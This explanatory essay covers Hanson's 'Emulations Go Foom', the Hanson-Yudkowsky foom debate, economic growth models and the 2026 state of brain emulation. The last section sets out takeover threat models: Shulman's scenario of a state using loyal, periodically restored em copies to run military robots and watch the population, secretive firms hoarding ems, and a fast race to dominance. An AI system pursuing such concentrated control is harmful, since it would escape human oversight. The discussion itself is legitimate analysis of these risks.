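# Robin Hanson's "Emulations Go Foom": brain emulations and an economy-wide takeoff

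## What happens in "Emulations Go Foom"?

The economist Robin Hanson published "Emulations Go Foom" on the blog Overcoming Bias on 22 November 2008. In it he imagines that companies learn to make whole brain emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains that respond as those brains would. He then considers how investors, rivals, customers and governments would probably react. He concludes that the whole world economy would start to grow faster. The leading company might earn trillions of dollars, but Hanson finds it hard to see how it could get far enough ahead to take over the world.

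Hanson wrote the post during a debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about "foom", a very fast rise in AI capability. They debated in particular whether one project could go through such a rise alone and leave the rest of the world behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange, with selected comments and guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller.

### The question in dispute

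Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that people could build it either by writing the software by hand or by emulating real brains. On 18 November Hanson wrote that they differed on the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it at less than 1% and thought Yudkowsky would put it above 10%.

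Hanson also described the case for a sudden takeover as he understood it. A machine can rewrite its own source code and redesign its own hardware, while people can hardly change their brains this way. The smarter the machine gets, the better it becomes at making itself smarter, so its growth accelerates. If its growth rate advantage is large enough, a single computer could within days go from less than human intelligence to being smart enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky preferred to describe a feedback loop in which an AI that puts much of its thinking into improving its own thinking makes almost no progress until it crosses a threshold, and then fooms.

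Hanson found the speed hardest to accept. On 30 November he wrote that the key issues came from a timescale much shorter than the leads teams have over one another and the time others need to react. The same comparison applies to the emulation scenario, where a two-week lead is decisive if a project needs one week to go from obscurity to dominance, but a rival two weeks behind can still compete if the project needs several years.

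### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson had opened the debate on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, which has found a set of tools that improve one another in a loop, with A helping to improve B, B helping to improve C, and C helping to improve A. The company plans to run this loop in private and keep the main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked readers to imagine they were venture capitalists and to consider what would convince them that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success, since a prize that size might justify investing on such a chance. He noted that loops of mutual improvement do happen but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

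The next day Hanson offered the closest real case he knew. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer, proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and he then led a skilled team that worked on the plan for years. In 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Hanson credits Engelbart with never suggesting that his team might take over the world. The team had about as good a head start on the most powerful invention of the century as anyone could ask for, yet it displaced almost nothing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed.

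Hanson uses his explanation of this failure again in "Emulations Go Foom". Engelbart already had the key insights, and Hanson doubts that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped him much. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, so a team that works in private misses most of them.

One failed team is weak evidence, and Yudkowsky had an answer to it. In the comments that he and Hanson reprint, he relied heavily on "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Engelbart's tools made his engineers somewhat more productive but didn't change their brains. Emulations fall awkwardly between these two cases, because the engineers are themselves a product that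 they can copy and make cheaper.

### What a project would have to build

Hanson relied on Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a report from the same autumn, for his account of the technology. Both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Hanson took part in the 2007 workshop behind the report. The basic idea is to scan a particular brain in detail, translate the images into a very large software model of its neurons and their connections, and run the model on suitable hardware. The model must be faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original brain. In the report's terms, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail.

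Brain emulation is attractive because nobody has to work out how intelligence arises. Engineers need to know what the brain's parts are, how they connect and how each one changes from moment to moment. A copy built from that knowledge would have the person's skills and memories. Sandberg and Bostrom add that researchers would still need to understand enough to know which data matter. There must also be some scale below which they can ignore finer detail, for instance by replacing the chemistry of a synapse with a simple rule for its effect on signals. If the brain has no such scale, emulation may be impossible. Hanson's scenario assumes that emulation works.

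Hanson called the resulting minds "bots" in the post, then suggested "ems" as an alternative in the comment thread. Yudkowsky replied "Let's go with 'ems'", though he wondered what was wrong with "uploads". Two days later Hanson was using "em" in his posts, and it later became his standard term.

### From the first investment to the first sale

Hanson begins by asking when investors would pay for the long and risky project of bringing down the cost of ems. An em that costs more to run than any human wage, adjusted for its speed, is of little direct use. But he estimates that exclusive rights to make one that costs less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars.

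Hanson suggests that an attempt with a 1% chance of success may be worthwhile for society once its cost falls to about a trillion dollars. For the expected value to cover that cost, success has to be worth at least $100 trillion, which was more than the whole world produced in a year at the time. He does not expect anyone to pay a trillion dollars. Successful investors would probably keep only a small fraction of the social value, and a group able to direct that much money would not believe the pitch, because too many smart-looking people make crazy claims.

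Hanson expects dozens of groups to try once an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. At those odds, an investor who spends a billion dollars breaks even on average if success earns them $100 billion, a thousandth of the $100 trillion benefit. The other 99.9% could go to customers and copycats. An investor who wants a return of 10% a year and waits ten years for the payoff would need about $260 billion, which is still small compared with many trillions.

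Hanson writes that few investors tolerate a decade of losses, so most of these groups would close within ten years, leaving behind lessons about what not to try. At his odds of 1% each, thirty-six independent attempts would have only about a 30% chance of producing at least one success. The scenario therefore probably needs several rounds of attempts, or better odds for later entrants as they learn from the failures and computers get cheaper.

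Sandberg and Bostrom are more cautious about funding. They think major investors would probably want solid demonstrations of the key technologies and a plausible path to profit. They also warn that a firm is unlikely to pursue the project without good prospects of owning what it develops. Hanson says that groups would try even if copycats were likely to profit more than they did. But the easy copying that keeps a leader from dominating the market also makes leading less attractive. In his guest post *Billion Dollar Bots*, James Miller suggests another motive. He argues that the first creators would win enormous prestige and a place in the history books, so many firms and rich individuals would build an em even at a large loss. Miller also points out that more hardware can make up for worse software, so the first em might run on billions of dollars' worth of computers.

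Eventually one project produces an emulation that is "clearly sane and cooperative". Hanson finds it hard to see how that project could be much more than a year ahead of the next, though he offers no data for this judgement. If many very different methods could work, rivals would have to retool before they could copy the winner, but he cannot imagine that many methods. He also expects news of even a very expensive success to attract enormous investment to the race. Although a year is short compared with a decade of development, it is long compared with the week to a month in which he expected the economy to double afterwards.

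The leading team now has to make its em cheaper. It tries many shortcuts in the software, checking after each one that the em is still sane. Hanson expects several orders of magnitude of savings to come easily and further savings to quickly become hard to find. Three orders of magnitude would cut the cost of running an em from $10 million a year to $10,000. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could save so much without understanding how the emulated mind works, and thought that a team with that understanding could also upgrade the ems. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably contain far more detail than it needed. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap gives him some support. They say that early emulations may need finer detail than later ones, because researchers may not yet know which elements are strictly necessary.

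A company starts selling ems when one costs substantially less than the wages of some profession whose members the company can scan. Selling makes it easier for secrets to get out, but Hanson thinks companies would find the revenue irresistible. They might need months or years to win regulatory approval and learn how to sell ems, and customers would need time to accept ems and reorganise their workplaces around them. The first team with a faithful emulation may not be the first to sell one, and the first to sell may not be the first to reach the much lower costs that bring in much larger revenues.

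Next, some groups try larger reorganisations of em minds, while others build the infrastructure that lets groups of sped-up ems work together as fast organisations, or even fast cities. The fastest ems go to priority projects such as better emulation software and computer chips. The entire world economy speeds up because minds are faster, hardware keeps improving and it can make as many workers as it needs. Ems and their owners soon dominate this economy. Hanson expects growth to settle at a new, faster rate, as it did after farming and after industry, because people find the easy improvements first and the hard ones remain. He allows that even faster growth, or final limits to growth, might follow within a few years.

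### Why no project takes over

Most of Hanson's case against a takeover rests on what he calls information leaks. On 16 November he had listed the factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when one win makes the next easier. It shrinks when quality depends on many small choices, when firms need inputs from each other, and when competitors can find out what the leader is doing and copy it. Shared standards make leaks more useful because rivals can then understand what they learn and use it in their own products.

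Hanson reads history the same way. Present-day life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other form of life on Earth, and humans gained a vast lead over other animals, but farmers and industrialists had far smaller leads over the people around them. He attributes the difference mainly to copying, since a chimpanzee could not pick up human innovations, while a farmer's neighbour could watch and learn. An em company would be in the farmer's position. Its success would depend on thousands of details of innovation and production, and on suppliers, marketers, distributors and regulators, so a single secret would not help it very much. When Shulman objected that companies and armies do keep some secrets for months or years, Hanson replied that he had claimed only that human projects leak much more than humans did to chimps. That is surely true, but his conclusion also requires the leaks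 to be fast compared with the growth a leader could achieve in the meantime.

As long as there is no strong world government or powerful cartel, Hanson expects competition to limit the leader, and self-interest to discourage the rich and powerful from "capricious devastation", as it always has.

Hanson still expects ems to cause much larger inequality than computers did. The winning firm might make many trillions more in profit than its rivals, enough to make Bill Gates look poor next to its shareholders and local residents. A leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. That dominance included an empire, so power could be highly concentrated even without the takeover Hanson rejects. He thinks the inequality would come from much the same sources as with computers, including culture, competing standards, marketing and regulation, and he recommends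 looking there for ways to reduce it.

Many of the commenters immediately raised war, slavery and the ethics of experiments on ems. Hanson replied, in the thread that he and Yudkowsky reprint, that the scenario assumes whole brain emulation without other forms of machine intelligence, and that he wanted to explore the need for "friendliness" in that case. Friendliness was Yudkowsky's term for an AI having good final goals, which matters a great deal if one AI is about to become more powerful than everybody else. Hanson's assumption leaves out a large part of the problem. Shulman had already asked when hand-coded AI would arrive, given that huge numbers of very fast em researchers could work on it, and Hanson left that question to other posts.

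Near the end of the thread, Yudkowsky remarked that "Any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity." Hanson agreed and concluded that the vast majority of fooms may be slow and need no friendliness, so anyone who thinks a particular foom is an exception has to give positive arguments for that view.

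## Why would emulations speed up the whole economy, and would they come first?

In "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson largely assumes that cheap ems would make the world economy grow much faster. He had argued for this five months earlier in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an essay in the June 2008 issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. There he uses "singularity" to mean a rare, abrupt jump in the growth rate, such as those that came with farming and industry.

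### The scarce input

Hanson first explains why most inventions have no visible effect on world growth. A tractor has thousands of parts, and continuing to improve any one of them helps the tractor less and less. Similarly, farming, mining, energy, transport and construction each make up a small part of a rich economy, and even radical nanotechnology would mostly cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which was less than 10% of US output. Human time and attention are a much larger input. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and much of the remaining third pays for labour indirectly.

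Machines have replaced workers for centuries without setting off an explosion in growth, so Hanson has to explain why ems would be different. He pictures all tasks as a landscape, with those that humans do best on high ground and those that machines do best under the sea. As machines get cheaper and smarter, the water rises and they take over the newly flooded tasks, but the tasks still on dry land become more valuable. For example, mass-produced cars ruined saddle makers but raised the pay of car designers. So far, the gains have mostly outweighed the losses.

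Hanson expects that if the cheapest smart machines are brain emulations, or ems, then once they are cheap enough to replace some workers, a small further drop in cost would let them take over a huge number of jobs at once. An em would have roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as a person, so one cheap enough to replace an accountant would be nearly cheap enough to replace an engineer.

Hanson gives three reasons why growth would then speed up. Factories could make workers far faster than people can raise and educate children, which he thinks could easily double or quadruple growth rates. Workers would also get cheaper as fast as computers do, and computer prices had long fallen much faster than the economy grew. Finally, a faster-growing economy would use more computers and spend more on developing them, so computers would improve faster.

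### A model with manufactured workers

Hanson had already put numbers on much of this in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a working paper from 1998. He starts from a standard production function:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Y is output, A the general level of technology, L labour, M ordinary computers and K all other capital, including education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, so doubling labour alone raises output by about 19%.

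In an economy with only human workers, investors can add factories and computers but not people. If they double both while the number of workers stays fixed, output rises by only 43%. Output grows proportionally less than capital with each such doubling, so returns on new investment keep falling unless technology improves.

Hanson then splits labour into H, the human workers, and U, machines able to do the same jobs. Nobody builds U while computers are expensive. Once machines are profitable, investors can expand the workforce along with everything else. Doubling all the inputs then raises output by 71% rather than 100%, because Hanson assumes diminishing returns to all inputs together to keep his estimates conservative. Without diminishing returns, the economy behaves like an AK model, in which output is proportional to capital and can keep growing indefinitely as capital accumulates, as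 the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* explains. Hanson makes the same comparison in *Robot Econ Primer*, a post on Overcoming Bias.

The steady growth rate g in the 1998 model is

- with human workers only: g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)
- with machine workers: g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Here a is the growth rate of general technology (1% a year), h is the growth rate of the human population (1.5%), and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson assumes these prices halve every two years, so p is about 35%. With machine workers, human population growth drops out of the formula and the weight on falling computer prices rises from 0.02 to 0.27.

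| Case | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Human workers only | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machine workers, computer prices halve every 2 years | 45% | 18 months |
| The same, but humans keep a fifth of labour's share | 31% | 27 months |
| Machine workers, computer prices halve every 4 years | 25% | 34 months |
| Machine workers, constant computer prices | 4.3% | 16 years |

The first three doubling times are Hanson's own, and the last two rows come from applying his formula to slower falls in computer prices. If computer prices stayed flat, manufactured workers would raise growth only from 2.9% to 4.3%. Nearly all of the tenfold jump comes from workers getting cheaper as fast as computers do.

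Hanson also tries a version of the model in which technology improves with experience. Lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 and raising computers' exponent by the same amount cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth never reaches a steady rate and keeps accelerating. These results are too sensitive to the exponents to be much use as a forecast.

### Bottlenecks

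In 2017, Aghion, Jones and Jones raised the best-known objection to this kind of model, which is that growth may be limited by what is "essential and yet hard to improve". Hanson allows for some jobs that only humans can do, as in the third row of the table, but his production function fixes those jobs' share of income. If the economy can't do without them, their share should rise as everything else gets cheaper, and they would hold back total output much more than the table suggests.

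Ems are a fairly good answer to this when the shortage is of workers. An em with a good enough robot body could do almost any human job, except those where customers insist on a human. Ems help less with shortages of energy, land or construction capacity. Hanson's model leaves out the delays these shortages cause, because it assumes that producers can make every kind of capital instantly and that capital never wears out. The omission matters only somewhat if the economy doubles every 18 months. If it doubles every two weeks, builders also have to double the number of power stations and chip factories every two weeks, or get far more out of the existing ones.

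### From 15 years to a few weeks

Hanson bases the two-week figure on past growth rates. In his IEEE Spectrum essay, he divides human history into growth modes, long eras with a roughly steady doubling time. The hunter-gatherer population grew from about 10,000 to 4 million in 2 million years, doubling about every 250,000 years. The farming economy doubled about every 900 years and the industrial economy about every 15 years. Farming therefore grew some 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry 60 times as fast as farming.

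Hanson expects a similar jump next time, and concludes that the economy would soon double in "a week to a month". But the numbers he gives imply a range of about three weeks (fifteen years divided by 250) to three months (fifteen years divided by 60).

The likely source of the discrepancy is his earlier paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, written in 1998 and revised in 2000. In it he fits two curves to estimates of world output since 2 million BC. One is a sum of four exponentials, in which industry has a doubling time of 15 years. The other, which he prefers, has three exponentials and allows the transitions between them to be sharp or gradual. In this fit industry's true doubling time is 6.3 years, and the world of 2000 was still partway through a slow transition to it. Dividing 6.3 years by 250 and by 60 gives 9 and 38 days, close to the essay's range. Peter Saint-Andre's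 *Phase Shifts* (2004) also describes Hanson's argument as going from a six-year doubling time to one of a week or two. But the 60-fold jump matches the 15-year doubling time. If industry doubles every 6.3 years, it grows more than 140 times as fast as farming, so the essay's range appears to combine the two fits.

The preferred curve reduces the squared error by only 8.5%, but the choice of curve greatly changes the predicted next doubling time. The preferred fit gives 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on which past jump it copies. The other gives anything from 18 days to four years, close to the range of between "one month and four years" that Hanson had given in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list message of June 1998.

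The preferred curve also does worse when tested. When Hanson refitted both curves using only data up to 1900, the sum of exponentials gave a forecast of 35-fold growth in output over the twentieth century, and the preferred curve gave 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. The preferred fit has industry overtaking the older mode in 2020, when its formula implies a doubling time of about 12.5 years, but world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. Hanson's growth model paper also cites a median forecast, from an early version of the historical work, that the economy would move to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025, but nothing like that has happened.

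Hanson knew he was extrapolating from very little. The agricultural and industrial revolutions give him two jumps in speed, and he gets a third or fourth only by including the growth of animal brains or the birth of the universe. In the essay he says we would be fools to confidently expect all the patterns to continue, though he thinks it would also be foolish to ignore them. When the essay came out, he complained on his blog that its opening was a bit too bold. In the magazine's version he expects a change more dramatic than those two revolutions, while his last draft said only that one "may" follow and that it would be "just as dramatic".

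### Other readings of the same history

One alternative is that growth has no separate modes and simply accelerates as the economy gets bigger. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models the growth rate as proportional to output raised to a power B. Using data back to 10,000 BC, he estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. Output on such a curve becomes infinite at a finite date, and Roodman's median estimate of that date is 2047. He reads the infinity figuratively, as a sign that output may yet rise enormously, most plausibly through AI, or that the system is less stable than it looks.

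Curves of this type have predicted poorly. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and predicted that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that the ancient data can support the smooth-acceleration story. In the discussion under that post, he leans towards a messier past in which each era had no clean growth pattern but had a rough limit on its growth rate. Roodman replies that growth may indeed accelerate in episodes, and that output in 1820 was surprisingly high by his own model. He also puts significant weight on the possibility that all the episodes are behind us. He says the data are so bad that fancy mathematics may give no more insight than "hand-wavy verbal debate".

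Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity grows by steady amounts, rather than by a steady percentage as economists usually assume. If so, its percentage growth rate falls over time. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, applied the idea to the distant past and found periods of linear growth separated by changes in the size of the increments. This could partly support Hanson, since it allows for rare breaks, though not for exponential growth between them.

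The better case for a speed-up rests on why growth accelerated and then stopped accelerating. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes a loop in which more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they got richer, and growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. AI that substituted well for human researchers and workers could restore the loop, and ems would do so directly, since factories would turn output into more minds. The objections Davidson discusses include that 30% annual growth is far outside anything observed, that no sector shows signs of it, and that limits to automation would probably prevent it. His argument supports faster growth but gives no reason to expect the next doubling time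 to be weeks.

### Why Hanson expected emulation first

Hanson's reason for expecting emulations to come first goes back to *If Uploads Come First*, which he published in the magazine Extropy in 1994. The brain is one of the most complex systems known, and designing a mind from scratch might be one of the hardest engineering tasks ever. In that case, computers could match the brain's raw power long before anyone could program them to think like a person. But programmers can move software to a new machine without understanding it, as long as they understand the language it is written in, and engineers could emulate a brain in the same way.

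Hanson later added evidence about the speed of AI research in *Robot Econ Primer*, drawing on a small, informal survey of AI experts. They typically estimated that their own subfields had gone 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability in 20 years, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, reaching human level would take 200 to 400 years, whereas he thought emulation was likely within a century. The 200-to-400-year estimate depends on subfields continuing at their old pace and on human-level AI requiring separate progress in each of them. General methods that improve many abilities at once would make both assumptions false.

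### Brain emulation and AI in 2026

In 2008 Hanson thought computers and scanners would be fast and cheap enough for brain emulation in a few decades, but that good models of every type of neuron part might take longer. He cited a model of about 10,000 neurons from a rat's cortex and a Stockholm simulation of 8 million neurons, neither of which copied a whole brain.

Researchers can now partly do that for a fly. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a March demonstration in which the company Eon Systems ran a model of 139,255 neurons and roughly 50 million synapses, wired like a real fruit fly's brain, inside a simulated body. The fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae. The model uses a very simple rule in which each neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires at a threshold. It has no rules for changing the connections, so the fly cannot form a memory,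 and an em with the same limitation could not learn a job. In September, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of the complete male fly brain. The wider map of the male's central nervous system has about 166,700 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

The field is small, too. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on its goals, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring areas. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) did not expect emulations soon and pointed to the failure of earlier large projects. They thought emulations, if they ever come, would probably arrive in the distant future or after human-level AI, which might speed up the work. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital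 twin of human brain* (2026), Stanford scientists plan to build their "digital twin" by training a model on data they will collect over five years, but others question whether this is feasible or useful. Their method also differs from emulation, which would build a model from a detailed scan of a particular person's brain.

Meanwhile, AI that isn't based on brain scans has advanced very quickly. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months. An update in November 2026 added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model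 capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Models do worse on tasks where success is hard to check. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, these systems do a great deal of skilled work, while the most advanced whole-brain model is of a fly and can't remember anything.

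Hanson's expectation that emulations would come first therefore looks wrong. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) concluded that machine learning's lead over brain uploading made Hanson's scenario less likely. Yudkowsky also underestimated the pace of deep learning, acknowledging in 2021 that it had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had pictured when arguing against Hanson.

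By 2015, Hanson had begun to plan for the other route. In his George Mason University proposal *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, he asked for three years of funding to study a world in which human-level AI comes from the steady accumulation of software tools, with no single actor in control. He noted that a partial or nearly finished emulation has far less economic value than a working one, so the change to an em economy would be jerky and hard to forecast. But software below the human level is already worth a lot, so its effects should arrive more gradually.

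Most of the growth argument still holds if AI arrives by a route other than brain emulation. In the 2008 essay, Hanson says that machines able to do most important mental tasks as well as people would be enough to speed up growth, and his 1998 model doesn't depend on brain scans. A version of that model in which computers take over jobs one type at a time still ends in much faster growth. But AI that is excellent at software and poor at judgement lacks a person's mix of abilities, which was Hanson's reason for expecting machines to take over a wide range of jobs at once. The jobs that such AI still does badly would keep limiting growth until they too could be automated.

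## Could one emulation project take over the world?

Hanson expected the leading emulation project to be at most about a year ahead, and expected information leaks to keep it from taking over. Yudkowsky, Shulman and Miller each gave reasons why a lead that short, or much shorter, could still be decisive.

### Faster people or better minds

In the comments on "Emulations Go Foom", Yudkowsky first objected that ems are not AI. He put them in the "modified-human family", with the usual human drawbacks. They might resent exploitation or slowly go insane, and their brains would be hard to improve without superhuman intelligence. An em who thinks a thousand times faster is still the same person, whereas an AI that rewrites itself may get better at doing so. Yudkowsky therefore saw Hanson's scenario as "just more of the same but faster", not as an intelligence explosion, in which each generation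 of minds designs a smarter one.

Up to this point, Yudkowsky's argument supports Hanson. But Yudkowsky thought the large savings Hanson expected made a takeover by one project a danger again, because a team that could make ems a thousand times cheaper could also upgrade them.

Hanson replies that the team would only be trimming unneeded detail from its first version. This is a good but incomplete answer. An engineer can shrink a music file by removing sounds that listeners can't hear, which takes some knowledge of hearing but none of composing. Likewise, a team could simplify an em's synapses and check that it is still sane without learning how it reasons. But nobody knows how much unneeded detail the first em would contain. If trimming makes ems ten times cheaper, but they would have to be a thousand times cheaper to find a market, the team has to find the remaining savings some other way,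 and Yudkowsky's objection applies again.

### Copies of the engineers

Shulman thought one project could pull far ahead even with ordinary human minds. His guest post, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), starts at the point where running an em costs less than hiring a skilled worker. By then, a billion-dollar project might employ thousands of researchers of very mixed ability. It can run another copy of one of its best engineers for less than it would cost to hire an outsider. The copy already knows the project, can run at high speed to study anything it doesn't know, and can then be duplicated many times. The project is then limited by its supply of computers rather than by a shortage of talent.

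Shulman describes the result with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years spent so far on improving emulations. The hardware, h, is the amount of computing the project has. The efficiency, e, is the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on s. Together they give

ds/dt = h · e(s)

Research makes ems cheaper, so the same computers can run more researchers, who do more research.

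Shulman gives no figures, but an invented example illustrates how strong the effect could be. Suppose the project has done 10,000 researcher-years of work. A staff of 1,000 people would need ten years to double that, while a million ems working at human speed would need under four days, even if they never got cheaper.

Now suppose that e is proportional to s^p, so that p measures how much each advance in knowledge improves efficiency. Starting with a million ems, the equation gives these times:

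| p | First doubling of knowledge | Ten doublings | Gain in efficiency after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 days | 226 days | 32-fold |
| 1 | 2.5 days | 25 days | about 1,000-fold |
| 1.5 | 2.1 days | 7 days | about 33,000-fold |

Each doubling comes sooner than the last only if p is greater than 1. If p is exactly 1, the doublings are evenly spaced, and if it is below 1, each takes longer than the one before. Ten times as much hardware makes everything happen ten times as fast, but it doesn't make slowing progress accelerate.

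Shulman goes further. He writes that steady doubling would need a different function e(s) for each amount of hardware, and that raising h tenfold gives "an immediate explosion of improvement in software". But in his own equation, p = 1 gives steady doubling with any amount of hardware, so the first claim holds only if he means one particular doubling time. Extra hardware would produce a burst of progress, but whether that burst is self-reinforcing depends on p.

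This correction weakens Shulman's case for a takeover less than his case for an explosion. Even at p = 0.5, where progress keeps slowing, a project with a million ems would make them about 50 times cheaper to run within a year. A rival with the same knowledge and 1,000 human researchers would improve its efficiency by about 5% in the same time. Under these assumptions, the one-year lead in Hanson's scenario would be an enormous advantage.

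The assumptions are generous, though. They include a million researchers being a thousand times as productive as a thousand, with no duplicated work, and p staying the same while the easy savings run out. They also include thinking being the main use of research time. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Total Nano Domination* (2008) asked how much of that time goes on compiling software, running simulations and doing experiments, and whether faster uploads would get results from a particle collider any sooner. If a tenth of the research time can't be shortened, even infinitely fast thinkers could speed up the whole by at most a factor of ten. Emulation research would suffer less than physics because many of its experiments run on computers, but every test would use hardware that could run another researcher.

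AI software raises the same question about returns to research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that the evidence suggests increasing returns but is highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models are misspecified.

### Getting the hardware and keeping the copies loyal

A million ems at $100,000 a year each would cost $100 billion a year. Shulman thought a government could hand its project a large share of the nation's server farms. A private firm could keep its ems on its own computers and sell music, books and computer games online without mentioning that ems had made them. It could also secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who controlled server farms. But he thought it absurd to expect a government to leave such a firm alone once it knew. He expected the state to seize the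 technology under national security laws and carry out the plan itself.

In the comments on Hanson's post, Shulman described how a state might then become a singleton. It would scan only able and loyal experts, test copies of them exhaustively, and regularly restore them from old saved versions so that their values didn't drift. Some copies would run military robots and watch the population while others worked on better ems. Hanson doubted that copies would cooperate so well. He argued that a firm seeking profit would pick people for sanity and earning power, and pointed out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. Shulman answered that the firm might not be free to seek profit, and that restoring saved versions would work without new knowledge of how to change human nature.

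Twins are weak evidence here because, unlike ems, they can't be restored to how they were before a quarrel. But restoring an em also erases what it has learned since, and Shulman's project needs engineers who keep learning. The project would have to give up some expertise to be surer of their loyalty, or find ways to pass on the knowledge without the memories. Shulman developed the idea further in a later paper, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, which discusses evolutionary pressures that favour groups of related ems willing to sacrifice themselves for the group.

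### Wholesale or retail

Hanson replied that Shulman's guest post rested on "a basic economic confusion". He argued that selling ems makes a firm rich, but anyone rich can pay for research, so a firm that is good at making ems has no special advantage in making cheaper ones. Yudkowsky objected that whoever has the cheapest ems gets the cheapest research done. Hanson told him to review opportunity cost, which is what an owner gives up by using something instead of selling or renting it out.

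Suppose an em costs $50,000 a year to run and customers will pay $150,000 to rent it. In Hanson's view, a project that keeps the em for its own research gives up $150,000 in rent, which is what a rival would pay to use it. Yudkowsky insisted that the project gets its ems "wholesale instead of retail", and that this advantage compounds. Hanson answered that if supplying yourself saved so much money, firms would form large cooperatives and sell to each other at wholesale prices. But real conglomerates usually become more efficient when they break up.

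Who is right depends on the supply of computers. If the project can't get any more, every em in its laboratory is one fewer to rent out, and Hanson's calculation is correct. If it can get more, it can run an extra researcher for $50,000 without losing a customer, while rivals have to pay $150,000 or make do with people. Hanson's cooperatives would gain little because competition usually keeps prices close to costs, but a project that alone knows how to make cheap ems has no such competition. Its advantage lasts only until others learn the secret, so the economic dispute also depends on how quickly the secret leaks.

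Shulman thought the firm would have good reason to guard that secret, because a monopoly on a rapidly improving technology is worth far more than a share of a competitive market. Yudkowsky added that many information companies keep their source code private and sell only services. Hanson had argued that the revenue from selling ems would be irresistible even if selling them risked more leaks, but a firm could earn much of that revenue with less risk by renting out ems that run on its own computers.

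Miller, an economist, defended Hanson by arguing that a lagging firm can borrow all it needs if investors expect it to make money in the long run, so the leader's profits give the leader no financial advantage. Shulman replied that lenders would first have to trust that courts could enforce their contracts and that no government would seize the firm. After an explosion inside one firm, its creditors might have to rely on its honour. Even with enough money, the laggard might need a long time to develop cheap ems, as Miller grants, and until then it could spend its loans only on human researchers or its rival's ems.

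### Would there be a race?

In "Billion Dollar Bots", Miller imagines a first em that is expensive and slow. With $300 million, a group could rent about $3 billion worth of computers for 1,000 hours. The em might need ten seconds to do one second of human thinking, so the whole demonstration would contain only about 100 hours of human thought, too little to conquer anything. But everyone would notice it, and because they would expect computers to get cheaper, they would know years in advance that ems were likely to transform the economy.

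Miller suspects governments would then spend trillions on emulation projects. The American and Chinese militaries might both prefer to go slowly and safely, but each would do better by rushing, whatever the other did. He hopes the United States will be so far ahead that China won't try to win and the Americans can take their time, but he doubts it. The long warning period he describes makes a surprise takeover by a small firm less likely and a race between states more likely.

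Yudkowsky considers a much tighter race in "Total Nano Domination". He assumes that people already have molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that can build things, including copies of themselves, atom by atom. A day before anyone else, one state makes ems that are sane enough to do research, while its rivals' ems still have seizures and memory faults. Its ems run 10,000 times as fast as people, so in an hour they do about a year's work and raise their speed to 100,000 times that of people. In the next hour they do more than a decade's work and raise it to a million times.

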